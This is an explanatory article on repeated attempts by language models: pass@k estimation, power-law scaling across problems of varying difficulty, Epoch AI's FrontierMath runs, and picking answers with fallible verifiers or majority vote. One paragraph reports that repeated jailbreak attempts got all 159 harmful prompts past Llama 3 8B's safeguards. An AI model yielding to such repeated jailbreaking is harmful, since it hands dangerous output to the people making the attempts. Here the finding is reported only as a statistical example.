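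*A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) gives a higher estimate of how many uncertain tokens matter. It studies diffusion language models, which don't have to fill in an answer's tokens from left to right. The researchers inserted each of the five likeliest tokens at uncertain positions and counted how many clearly different meanings resulted. They found two or more meanings at 44 percent of the positions in school mathematics problems and at 79 percent in harder ones. The two papers use different standards as well as different models. Replacing an 8 with a 9 changes the meaning of a sentence but not the strategy, although it can still make the answer wrong, as in the physics question.

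### Eleven attempts at one research problem

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, one of ten extra runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Tier 4 solved a problem that no earlier model had solved. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, wrote the problem. NDTV reports that he had developed it over nearly 20 years and that his own solution fills about 13 pages. In March 2026 he called the model's solution "very nice, clean" and almost human.

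Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* compares the model's eleven attempts at this problem. Each attempt started from scratch under the same conditions and used roughly 100,000 tokens of reasoning or more. Naskręcki wrote the analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Some summary figures in the analysis contradict its tables, so the results for the individual runs are more reliable.

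The problem asks for the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects, and the answer is a large integer. To keep the problem usable as a test, Naskręcki describes the seven steps of the official solution only in outline:

1. Find a relevant structure of lower dimension.
2. Compute a number that characterises the objects.
3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class.
4. Derive a set of auxiliary objects from them.
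5. Express the count in terms of the auxiliary objects.
6. Work out which cases satisfy the problem's constraints.
7. Use a symmetry to simplify the final calculation.

All eleven runs began the same way. In the first 20 to 30 percent of their tokens, they identified an algebraic structure, computed a key quantity, tried small cases by brute force, and worked out how two natural ways of counting the solutions are related.

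The runs then split among five strategies. Some used tools from analytic number theory, and others broke the object down into simpler components. Some reasoned about the dimension of the parameter space, some sorted the auxiliary objects into classes to see which were allowed, and three extrapolated from the small cases. All but one run combined two or three of these strategies. Naskręcki compares whole transcripts and does not trace the splits to individual tokens, so we know that the methods varied but not which words made the difference.

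The score in this table gives one point for each completed step and half a point for a partial one:

| Run | Strategies used | Score out of 7 | Submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | guess, 6.8% too high |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | zero |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | zero |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | program, wrong |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | program, wrong |
| 6 | 2 | 2.5 | program, wrong |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | program, wrong |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | guess, 6.5% too high |
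| 9 | 3 | 4.5 | program, wrong |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | guess, 6.4% too high |
| 11 | 3 | 7 | program, correct |

A separate table marks each step as complete, partial or missing. For each of the ten failed runs, the marks total half a point to one point more than the score, but the order of the runs is the same.

Every run got at least partway through the first two steps. Three runs missed the third step entirely, and nine missed the seventh. Naskręcki emphasises that the attempts collectively covered most of the solution, which is true if partial steps count. But only the successful run completed steps 3, 5 and 7, so pooling the ten failed runs would still leave three of the seven steps incomplete.

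According to the analysis, runs that wrote code scored 5.7 times as high as the others, averaging 3.4 compared with 0.6. The first average leaves out the successful run, and the second leaves out run 3. With all eleven runs included, the averages are 4.0 and 1.0, a ratio of 4. Naskręcki suggests that writing code forces a model to reason more rigorously. Some runs could also have written code because they already understood more of the problem and so had more to put into a program.

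The conclusion that depth beats breadth also does not fit the table. The analysis describes runs 2, 8 and 10 as exploring many strategies superficially, but they used only one or two each, while most of the better runs used three.

With one success in eleven runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 41 percent. One in eleven is probably too high an estimate, since the problem attracted attention because a run had solved it. The case also doesn't reflect what models can do now. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on a revised version of Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones in that version.

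Little in the successful run distinguished it from the others. The model called its answer "our best guess" and, as in the other runs, expressed doubts, partly because it could not run its program on the full-size problem within the session and so had no way to check the result.

Five of the ten failures came from two shared errors. In runs 2 and 3, the model found that one component of the answer vanishes, wrongly concluded that no cases satisfied the constraints, and answered zero. The three guesses were all too high, which is weak evidence of a common cause, because three independent guesses would fall on the same side of the right answer a quarter of the time. Their errors were also within half a percentage point of one another, which is stronger evidence. Naskręcki suspects that these runs used the same wrong approximation for the number of allowed cases.

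These guesses were also closer to the right answer than any other wrong submission, although they came from three of the lowest-scoring runs. Their average is 6.6 percent too high, whereas independent errors would partly cancel.

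## How much do more attempts gain, and why do the gains slow down?

Suppose GPT-5.4 really does solve Naskręcki's problem in one out of eleven attempts on average. Another eleven attempts would then have about a 65 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution. Each attempt fails with a probability of 10/11, and these probabilities multiply because each attempt uses its own random draws, so all eleven fail about 35 percent of the time.

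The same reasoning works for any single problem. If the success rate is *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The formula holds even though several of Naskręcki's failed runs shared the same errors. A model that often makes the same mistake on a problem has a low *p*, but a mistake in one attempt has no effect on the next.

| Success rate | Attempts for a 50% chance of success | Attempts for a 95% chance |
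|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

Gains shrink even on a single problem. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the first ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, the next ten add 23 percentage points, and the ten after that add 8. A later attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed, which becomes less likely with each attempt.

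A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this probability over all its problems. The average usually rises much more slowly than the formula for one problem suggests, because some problems are far harder than others.

### Estimating pass@k

Researchers don't know the true success rate, so they make *n* attempts at a problem and count the correct ones, *c*. They can then use *c*/*n* as the success rate in the formula. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, this gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67.

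That method gives estimates that are too low on average. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used a better one, which they credit to Chen and colleagues (2021). It considers every possible group of *k* attempts from the *n* that the researchers made, and counts how many groups contain at least one correct attempt:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. There are 252 ways to choose 5 attempts from 10, and 56 of them include only attempts from the 8 failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

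A smaller example shows why the method of Chen and colleagues is better than the obvious one. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50 percent, so its true pass@2 is 75 percent, and a researcher makes two attempts. Both fail a quarter of the time, one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. In these three cases, the obvious method gives 0, 75 and 100 percent, for an average of 62.5 percent. Their method gives 0, 100 and 100 percent, for an average of 75 percent, which matches the true value. It works because any group of *k* attempts from the full set is a fair sample of *k* attempts.

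For a benchmark, researchers average the estimates over all the problems. Out of ten formulas for each of the office worker's four tasks, the chatbot got 3, 10, 1 and 0 right, so the pass@5 estimates are 92, 100, 50 and 0 percent. Their average is 60 percent, which is between the pass@1 of 35 percent and the pass@10 of 75 percent.

The method cannot estimate pass@k when *k* is larger than the number of attempts. It also gives 0 for a problem with no correct attempts, even if a later attempt would have succeeded.

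### Benchmarks with the same pass@1

Someone who knows only a model's pass@1 cannot work out its pass@k. In each of these three benchmarks, one attempt in ten is correct on average:

| Success rates of the problems | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every problem | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 20% on half, zero on the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 100% on a tenth, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

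Repeated attempts help most when the successes are spread evenly over the problems. In the third benchmark they don't help, because the model solves each problem either on the first attempt or never. Real benchmarks usually mix easy, hard and practically impossible problems, and the proportions determine how much repeated attempts help.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues named their 2024 paper after the infinite monkey theorem, which holds that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random forever would eventually type any given text. Likewise, a language model that gives every possible answer some probability would eventually solve every problem. The researchers tested how many problems models could solve in a practical number of attempts. They made up to 10,000 attempts per problem, using models that were small even at the time.

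| Model | Test | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite, repairs to real software | 15.9% | 56% (k = 250) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (k = 10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH, mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (k = 10,000) |

The 56 percent on SWE-bench Lite beat the best single-attempt result of the time, 43 percent. The software's own tests could check each attempt, so the higher score meant more working repairs. More attempts with a cheap model could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the problems for $10.80 in total, whereas one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39.

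Llama-3-8B-Instruct found a correct answer to 82.9 percent of the MATH problems within 100 attempts and to 98.4 percent within 10,000. These figures apply only when someone can recognise a correct answer, which is a separate difficulty. Some of the correct answers, especially those from the tiny Pythia model, were probably lucky guesses. The check covered only the final answer, and many answers in school mathematics are small whole numbers that a model will hit by chance in 10,000 tries.

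These gains are large, but much smaller than they would be if all problems were equally hard. If the DeepSeek model had a 15.9 percent success rate on every repair, 20 attempts at each would solve 97 percent of them. In the experiment, 250 attempts solved 56 percent. The eight Pythia models produced no correct programs on CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

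Within a family of models, the curves had similar shapes. When the researchers plotted pass@k against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, they could slide one model's curve sideways until it roughly covered another's. Sliding a curve along this scale multiplies the number of attempts by a constant, so a weaker model in the family needs roughly a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach the same score.

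### How easy and hard problems add up to a power law

Brown and colleagues also fitted a formula to the curves:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ *a* × *k*⁻ᵇ

Here *a* and *b* are positive numbers that depend on the model and the test. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the share of unsolved problems. For example, it is 0.051 when 5 percent are unsolved. The right side is a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time *k* doubles. The fit was good for most models and tests but poor for some, most noticeably Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs.

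This pattern is puzzling because the failure rate on a single problem, (1 − *p*)ᵏ, shrinks by the same factor with every extra attempt, and such exponential decline is much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the slower decline of the average failure rate to differences in difficulty between problems. The first attempts solve the easy problems, so the remaining problems are harder on average, and each further attempt solves a smaller share of them.

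The simplest example is a benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The expected share of problems still unsolved after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over these rates, which is 1/(*k* + 1). That is half of the problems after one attempt, 9 percent after ten, and 1 percent after a hundred. If every problem had a success rate of 50 percent, only 0.1 percent would remain unsolved after ten attempts.

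The exponent *b* comes from how success rates are distributed among the hardest problems. After *k* attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the problems with a success rate far above 1/*k* and has probably not solved those with a rate far below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with a success rate below 1/*k*. If the share of problems with a success rate below a small value *x* is proportional to *x*ᵇ, the unsolved share is roughly proportional to (1/*k*)ᵇ, which is the power law.

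The exact calculation describes the success rates near zero by a density of *C* × *p*ᵇ⁻¹, with *C* a constant. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ᵏ is close to *e*⁻ᵏᵖ, so the average failure rate is

∫ *C* *p*ᵇ⁻¹ *e*⁻ᵏᵖ d*p* ≈ *C* Γ(*b*) *k*⁻ᵇ

where Γ(*b*), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given *b*. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. If a benchmark follows the power law at large *k*, then under mild conditions its success rates must have this density near zero.

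*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had derived the same law by assuming that problem difficulty follows a Beta distribution. Fitted to the data of Brown and colleagues, Levi's model gives an exponent of about 0.35. At that exponent, halving the number of unsolved problems takes about seven times as many attempts, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 700 times as many.

### What the power law assumes

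The derivation requires problems with success rates arbitrarily close to zero. If even the hardest problem has a reasonable success rate, failures decline faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found an example in data on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. For most models, the success of repeated jailbreaks followed a power law, but all 159 harmful prompts succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the permitted number of attempts. Failures declined faster for this model because none of the prompts was very resistant to jailbreaking.

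The opposite exception is a benchmark that includes problems the model can never solve. On such a benchmark, pass@k levels off below 100 percent. Levi allows for this by multiplying the whole formula by a maximum score. A finite benchmark also cannot follow a power law forever. If a model has some chance of solving each of the 128 problems, the hardest one eventually determines the rest of the curve, and the chance of failing every attempt at it declines exponentially.

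In Levi's alternative explanation, all problems are equally hard, but each new attempt adds less than the one before because the attempts resemble one another. For instance, if the *i*-th attempt counts for 1/√*i* of an independent one, 100 attempts are worth about 19 independent ones. This model fits the curves too, so we can't tell from the average curve alone which explanation is right. But attempts with separate random draws are independent, which favours the explanation that problems vary in difficulty. The attempts look related only to someone who doesn't know the problem's success rate, because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

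Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each problem separately and found that the failure rate on each one fell exponentially as attempts increased. This is weaker confirmation than it seems if they used Chen and colleagues' estimator for these curves. That estimator uses only the number of correct attempts, not their order, so it produces a roughly exponential decline for any problem with at least one correct attempt.

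### Predicting a large k from a small one

Running ten thousand attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to predict pass@10,000 from a hundred attempts. They usually calculate pass@k for several small values of *k*, fit a straight line on logarithmic scales, and extend the line to *k* = 10,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the distribution of success rates across problems and then calculate pass@k from it. Problems with no correct attempts are hard to place in this distribution. If a hundred attempts at a problem all fail, its success rate is probably low, but it could be 0.5 percent or 0.0005 percent. The researchers know how many such problems there are, so they choose a smooth distribution that puts about the right share of problems in this lowest range.

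On artificial data whose true exponent was known, the method's error was about a tenth of the straight-line fit's, and the straight-line fit needed 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to be as accurate. On the real data, the two methods gave similar exponents when they used every attempt.

The artificial data followed a power law by design, so this test doesn't show how well the method predicts a ceiling. A very hard problem and an impossible one can both produce a hundred failures in a row. The prediction for 10,000 attempts therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution in the range where there are no successes to check it against.

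### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

FrontierMath is a stricter test than school mathematics because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are very rare. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Each attempt could use up to 1 million tokens, ten times Epoch AI's usual limit.

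| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Gain from doubling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

When Epoch AI tested how pass@k grows with the number of runs, each doubling added about one point less than the one before. Some earlier results had suggested that pass@k grows in proportion to the logarithm of *k*, which would mean that every doubling adds the same number of points and enough doublings would solve the whole benchmark. If the trend Epoch AI found continues, going to 64 runs would add another half a point, and further runs would add nothing. Epoch AI therefore guessed that GPT-5 would never reach 50 percent, though it couldn't rule out a curve that continues to rise very slowly.

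The gains also slow down more than a power law would predict. The first doubling of attempts solved about 8 percent of the problems still unsolved at that point, and the last doubling solved 2.5 percent. Under a power law, that share would eventually stay constant. A group of problems with success rates at or near zero would produce this pattern.

Epoch AI intended to run GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, but a software bug caused it to run at medium. This probably made little difference, since GPT-5 scored 25 and 27 percent at the two settings with the usual token budget.

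Trying other models helped more than rerunning the same one. Epoch AI pooled the 32 runs with 95 runs of other models and of GPT-5 in other setups. Together, these runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 percent. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other run solved. Sixteen runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, solved 14 that no other group of runs did, probably because some FrontierMath problems require obscure knowledge that can be found by searching.

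However, 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved in at least two of the six groups of runs, which suggests that models from different companies have similar strengths. Epoch AI estimated that unlimited further runs of all these models would solve less than 70 percent of the benchmark, but called this guesswork.

### What 132 failures can show

Epoch AI then tested whether GPT-5 could solve more problems with many more attempts. It picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved in any run, and had GPT-5 attempt each one 100 more times. All 1,000 attempts failed.

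Counting the original 32 runs, GPT-5 had now failed each of the ten problems 132 times. If its success rate on one of them were 2.2 percent, the probability of 132 failures in a row would be 0.978¹³², or about 5 percent, so the true rate is probably below 2.2 percent. Epoch AI picked these problems because the first 32 attempts had failed, so a stricter calculation uses only the 100 new attempts and puts the upper limit at 3 percent. The average success rate across the ten problems is probably below 0.3 percent, because a higher average would very likely have produced at least one success in the 1,000 new attempts.

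A problem with a success rate below 2.2 percent may still be solvable. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The success rate is then 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and it takes about 709 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. GPT-5 would have an 88 percent chance of failing all 132 attempts at such a problem, so the results would hardly distinguish it from an impossible one.

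The ten problems are also a small sample of the 125 that no run had solved. If a quarter of the 125 had been easy to solve with 100 more attempts, a random draw of ten would still have missed all of the easy ones about 5 percent of the time. The experiment makes it unlikely that more than a quarter were this easy, but a quarter is about 31 problems, or a tenth of the benchmark.

The benchmark's answer key may also be wrong. If so, a correct solution counts as a failure every time, and the measured success rate stays at zero however good the model is. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10 percent of the FrontierMath problems, but in May 2026 it announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The following month, it corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1-3 and removed 5, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*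 (2026).

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, so the errors had been causing models to lose credit. Flaws in the benchmark therefore probably explain some of the apparent ceiling in the 32 runs, although the flawed problems may not be the ones GPT-5 failed to solve. In a smaller case from Tier 4, a grading fault in one problem caused correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 to be marked wrong, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

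### Did later models get past the ceiling?

Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the corrected Tiers 1–3 in June 2026, or about 248 of 285 private problems. This is well above 70 percent, the guessed limit for the models of October 2025. Earlier models had solved 165 problems, so Fable 5 must have solved at least about 83 that no earlier run had solved. But the 123 corrections could account for all 83, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the models improved.

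Scores on the uncorrected version avoid this difficulty. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on Tiers 1–3, while GPT-5 had solved 46 percent at least once in 32 runs. The newer model therefore solved at least ten problems that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 runs. Its score was still below the 57 percent that the pooled models had reached.

FrontierMath Tier 4 gives the clearest evidence of progress on problems that no model had solved. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run in January 2026, models had solved 13 of the 48 private problems across all runs. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13, plus 4 that no model had solved before. Those 4 were more than a quarter of the problems it solved.

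By March, the total had reached 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one new problem, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The other new problem was Naskręcki's. Together, the ten extra GPT-5.4 runs solved 38 percent of Tier 4, matching the score of the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro.

GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in the corrected Tier 4 in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that this solution resembled his own. Models have now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, counting all runs of all models.

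In October 2025, Epoch AI proposed tracking whether future gains came from problems that models had already solved occasionally, which would mean better reliability, or from problems they had never solved, which would mean greater ability. The ten-step solution shows that the two can be hard to separate. If the old model gets each step right 50 percent of the time and a new one does so 80 percent of the time, the success rate on the whole problem rises from 0.1 percent to 11 percent. The problem looks newly solvable, although the new model is only more reliable at steps that the old one already got right half the time.

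### Repeated attempts at open problems

With Tier 4 nearly exhausted, the newest results on repeated attempts come from problems that no mathematician had solved. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős* that were open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so lucky guesses and faulty answer keys are not a concern. However, a conjecture might be impossible to prove or disprove.

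A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 with one attempt each and a spending limit of $300 per attempt. Four other models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, and the total rose to 5:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | disproved | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | proved | 4 of 4 |
| #1 | disproved | 2 of 4 |
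| #548 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | proved | 1 of 3 |

The model made between two and five complete attempts at each of another 56 conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. Three failures are weak evidence about a single conjecture, because a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would still fail three times in a row 73 percent of the time. But few of the 56 conjectures can have a success rate that high, because otherwise at least one of the 172 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded.

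The model therefore seems to settle a few conjectures every time and many others rarely or never. This leaves only a small number for which a few more attempts help. If the fractions in the table were the true success rates, one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures would settle about 5 percent of them on average, and unlimited attempts at these five would raise that to 7 percent.

A model that succeeds on every attempt at a problem may have found more than one argument. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of #74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of #126 also contain three. The two disproofs of #1 appear to be essentially the same.

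The original run cost roughly $20,000, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Of the three additional results, only #548 and #571 depended on the extra attempts. The model had already disproved #1 in the original run, but that cost $405, which was over the limit. The other two also cost more than $300 each, so a single attempt at each with a larger budget might have been enough.

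## How can the right answer be picked from many attempts?

GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem in one of eleven attempts, and Epoch AI knew which one because it had the answer key. The successful run looked much like the others, so a user without the key could easily have chosen one of the ten failures. Users working on a new problem have the same difficulty because they have no answer key.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measure this difficulty as the generation-verification gap, which is pass@k minus the share of problems for which a selection method returns a correct answer. The gap can be very large. In the MATH experiment by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually found a correct answer to almost every problem. The researchers also tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key.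 Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts improved the method that gained most only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

A user without an answer key can test each attempt with a verifier, return the answer that most attempts agree on, or have a second model score the attempts and return the one with the highest score.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

A verifier checks each attempt separately, so the user can keep sampling until one passes. If the verifier is always correct, the chance of success within k attempts is pass@k.

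Suppose instead that each attempt at a problem has a 10 percent chance of being right and passing the check, a 5 percent chance of being wrong but passing, and an 85 percent chance of failing. The user returns the first attempt that passes.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 5 | 37% | 19% | 44% |
| 10 | 54% | 27% | 20% |
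| 20 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 50 | 67% | 33% | under 0.1% |

More attempts make it more likely that at least one will pass. But an attempt that passes has a two in three chance of being right, no matter how many attempts came before it, so the chance of a right answer never exceeds 67 percent.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If an attempt is right and passes with probability *a*, and is wrong but passes with probability *b*, the chance of returning a right answer after *n* attempts is

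*a* / (*a* + *b*) × [1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)ⁿ]

The bracket approaches 1 as *n* grows, which leaves *a* / (*a* + *b*). The result is the same if the user makes all *n* attempts and picks at random from those that pass.

The verifier in the example could be quite good. If the model's success rate is 10 percent, this verifier passes every right attempt and only 5.6 percent of the wrong ones. On a harder problem that the model gets right 1 percent of the time, the same verifier would pass 5.5 wrong attempts for every right one, so only 15 percent of the attempts it passed would be right.

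Verifiers also reject right attempts. If a verifier never passes a wrong attempt, rejecting half of the right ones only about doubles the number of attempts the user needs. In the example, though, the same rejections would cut *a* from 10 to 5 percent, and an attempt that passes would then be right only half the time. Rejections do the most harm when there is no second attempt. Iyengar examined a software repair agent with a language model as the verifier. With one attempt per issue, submitting only the repairs that the verifier rated at 50 percent or higher lowered the share of fixed issues from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

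Even the tests in software benchmarks have such faults. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail the same program on the next. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the benchmark lists as correct.

### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of false positives on short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier, then used much larger test sets, written by other researchers for the same tasks, to check whether the programs that passed were correct. They collected at least 200 attempts per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, from models ranging from early code generators to GPT-4o.

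One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program generated by CodeGen-6B also cut off the decimals, turning 2.5 into 2, but still passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Some models' passing programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts would have let those models catch up with it. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

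Stroebl and colleagues then counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong program that passed as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They counted no loss for making an attempt. When a wrong program that passed counted as a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When that loss was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero, because even the first attempt lost more than it gained on average.

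Later attempts are riskier because the tasks still unsolved by then are mostly hard ones, the same effect that slows the growth of pass@k. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with rounded figures for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58 percent of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87 percent, and 42 percent are hard, with a success rate of 13 percent. The tests pass every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For a task on which all earlier attempts have failed the tests, these figures give the following chances:

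| Attempt | Task is hard | Passes and is right | Passes but is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2nd | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3rd | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the calculated best number of attempts is two. The experimental results varied more between language models than this calculation suggests. For the Code Llama and Command models, false positives increased only gradually with more attempts, so the best number was much higher when wrong programs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference.

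In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same increase in mathematics. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce both a solution that an automatic verifier accepted and one that it rejected, and had human experts grade accepted solutions. The experts judged 28 percent of these solutions wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35 percent on those that needed three or four, and 49 percent on those that needed five to eight. Two language models that graded the same kind of solutions found far fewer errors, at most 24 percent in the hardest group. Using a language model to audit a verifier can therefore make the verifier look more accurate than it is.

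Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released and reported a result that seems to contradict theirs. Only 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original HumanEval tests, compared with 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. Both results hold because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model can have a higher first share and a lower second one because it writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 20 percent of the time and 5 percent of its wrong programs pass. Then 4 percent of its attempts are false positives, which is one in six of those that pass. If a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and 30 percent of its wrong programs pass, only 3 percent of its attempts are false positives, or about one in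 thirty of those that pass.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The formula applies to any model, but someone who switches to a stronger one has to measure the verifier's errors again, because the verifier may accept the new model's wrong programs more often.

### Proof checkers and stricter tests

The ceiling disappears if *b* is zero. Proof checkers come closest to this. If Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows, however many failed proofs came before it. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore didn't make GPT-6 Astra's results on the Erdős conjectures less trustworthy by giving the model more attempts. Lean guarantees only the statement as someone wrote it in Lean, so a person still has to make sure it matches the original problem. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also point out that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof, and it can't help with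 a medical question or a summary.

For programs, the usual remedy is more tests. In the example with 10 and 5 percent, cutting the false positives from 5 to 1 percent would raise the ceiling from 67 to 91 percent. The larger test sets for HumanEval and MBPP caught many wrong programs that the original tests had passed, so this kind of improvement is possible. But the larger sets can also miss errors. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a program that passed all the larger tests was correct, so their figures may understate the problem.

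### Majority vote

Voting picks the most common final answer from several attempts, so it needs no checker. The winning answer needs the most votes, but not a majority. Voting suits questions whose answer is a number or a letter. It doesn't work directly for essays or programs, because two good ones almost never match word for word.

Whether voting works depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. For example, a model might get each of two problems right in 30 percent of attempts. On the first problem, no two wrong attempts give the same answer, while on the second, 40 percent of all attempts give the same wrong answer and the remaining 30 percent give various other wrong answers.

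| Attempts | At least one is right | Vote is right: scattered errors | Vote is right: 40% wrong favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 11 | 98% | 90% | 35% |
| 25 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 27% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 12% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | under 0.1% |

When errors are scattered, two right attempts are enough to win the vote, so voting makes a model that is usually wrong reliable. On the other problem, a few votes help slightly because the scattered errors are outvoted. After that, more votes only make the most common wrong answer more likely to win. After 100 attempts, it leads the right answer by 10 votes on average, and chance typically moves that lead by about 8. After 1,000 attempts, it leads by 100 on average, and chance typically moves the lead by only about 26.

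Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, with enough attempts, voting returns the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. This follows from the law of large numbers, because each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that a single attempt gives that answer. As the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting over a whole benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems whose most probable answer is right.

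### How far voting falls short

To see how low the limit can be, Bay and Yearick reanalysed attempts that other researchers had published. In one set, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from 2024, made 256 attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A single attempt was right about 27 percent of the time. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88 percent of the problems, but the vote was right on only 45 percent. The vote's accuracy barely changed after about 64 attempts.

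Only 20 percent of the problems had a success rate above one half, so on most of the problems that the vote got right, most of the model's attempts were wrong. The right answer won because the wrong attempts were split among different answers.

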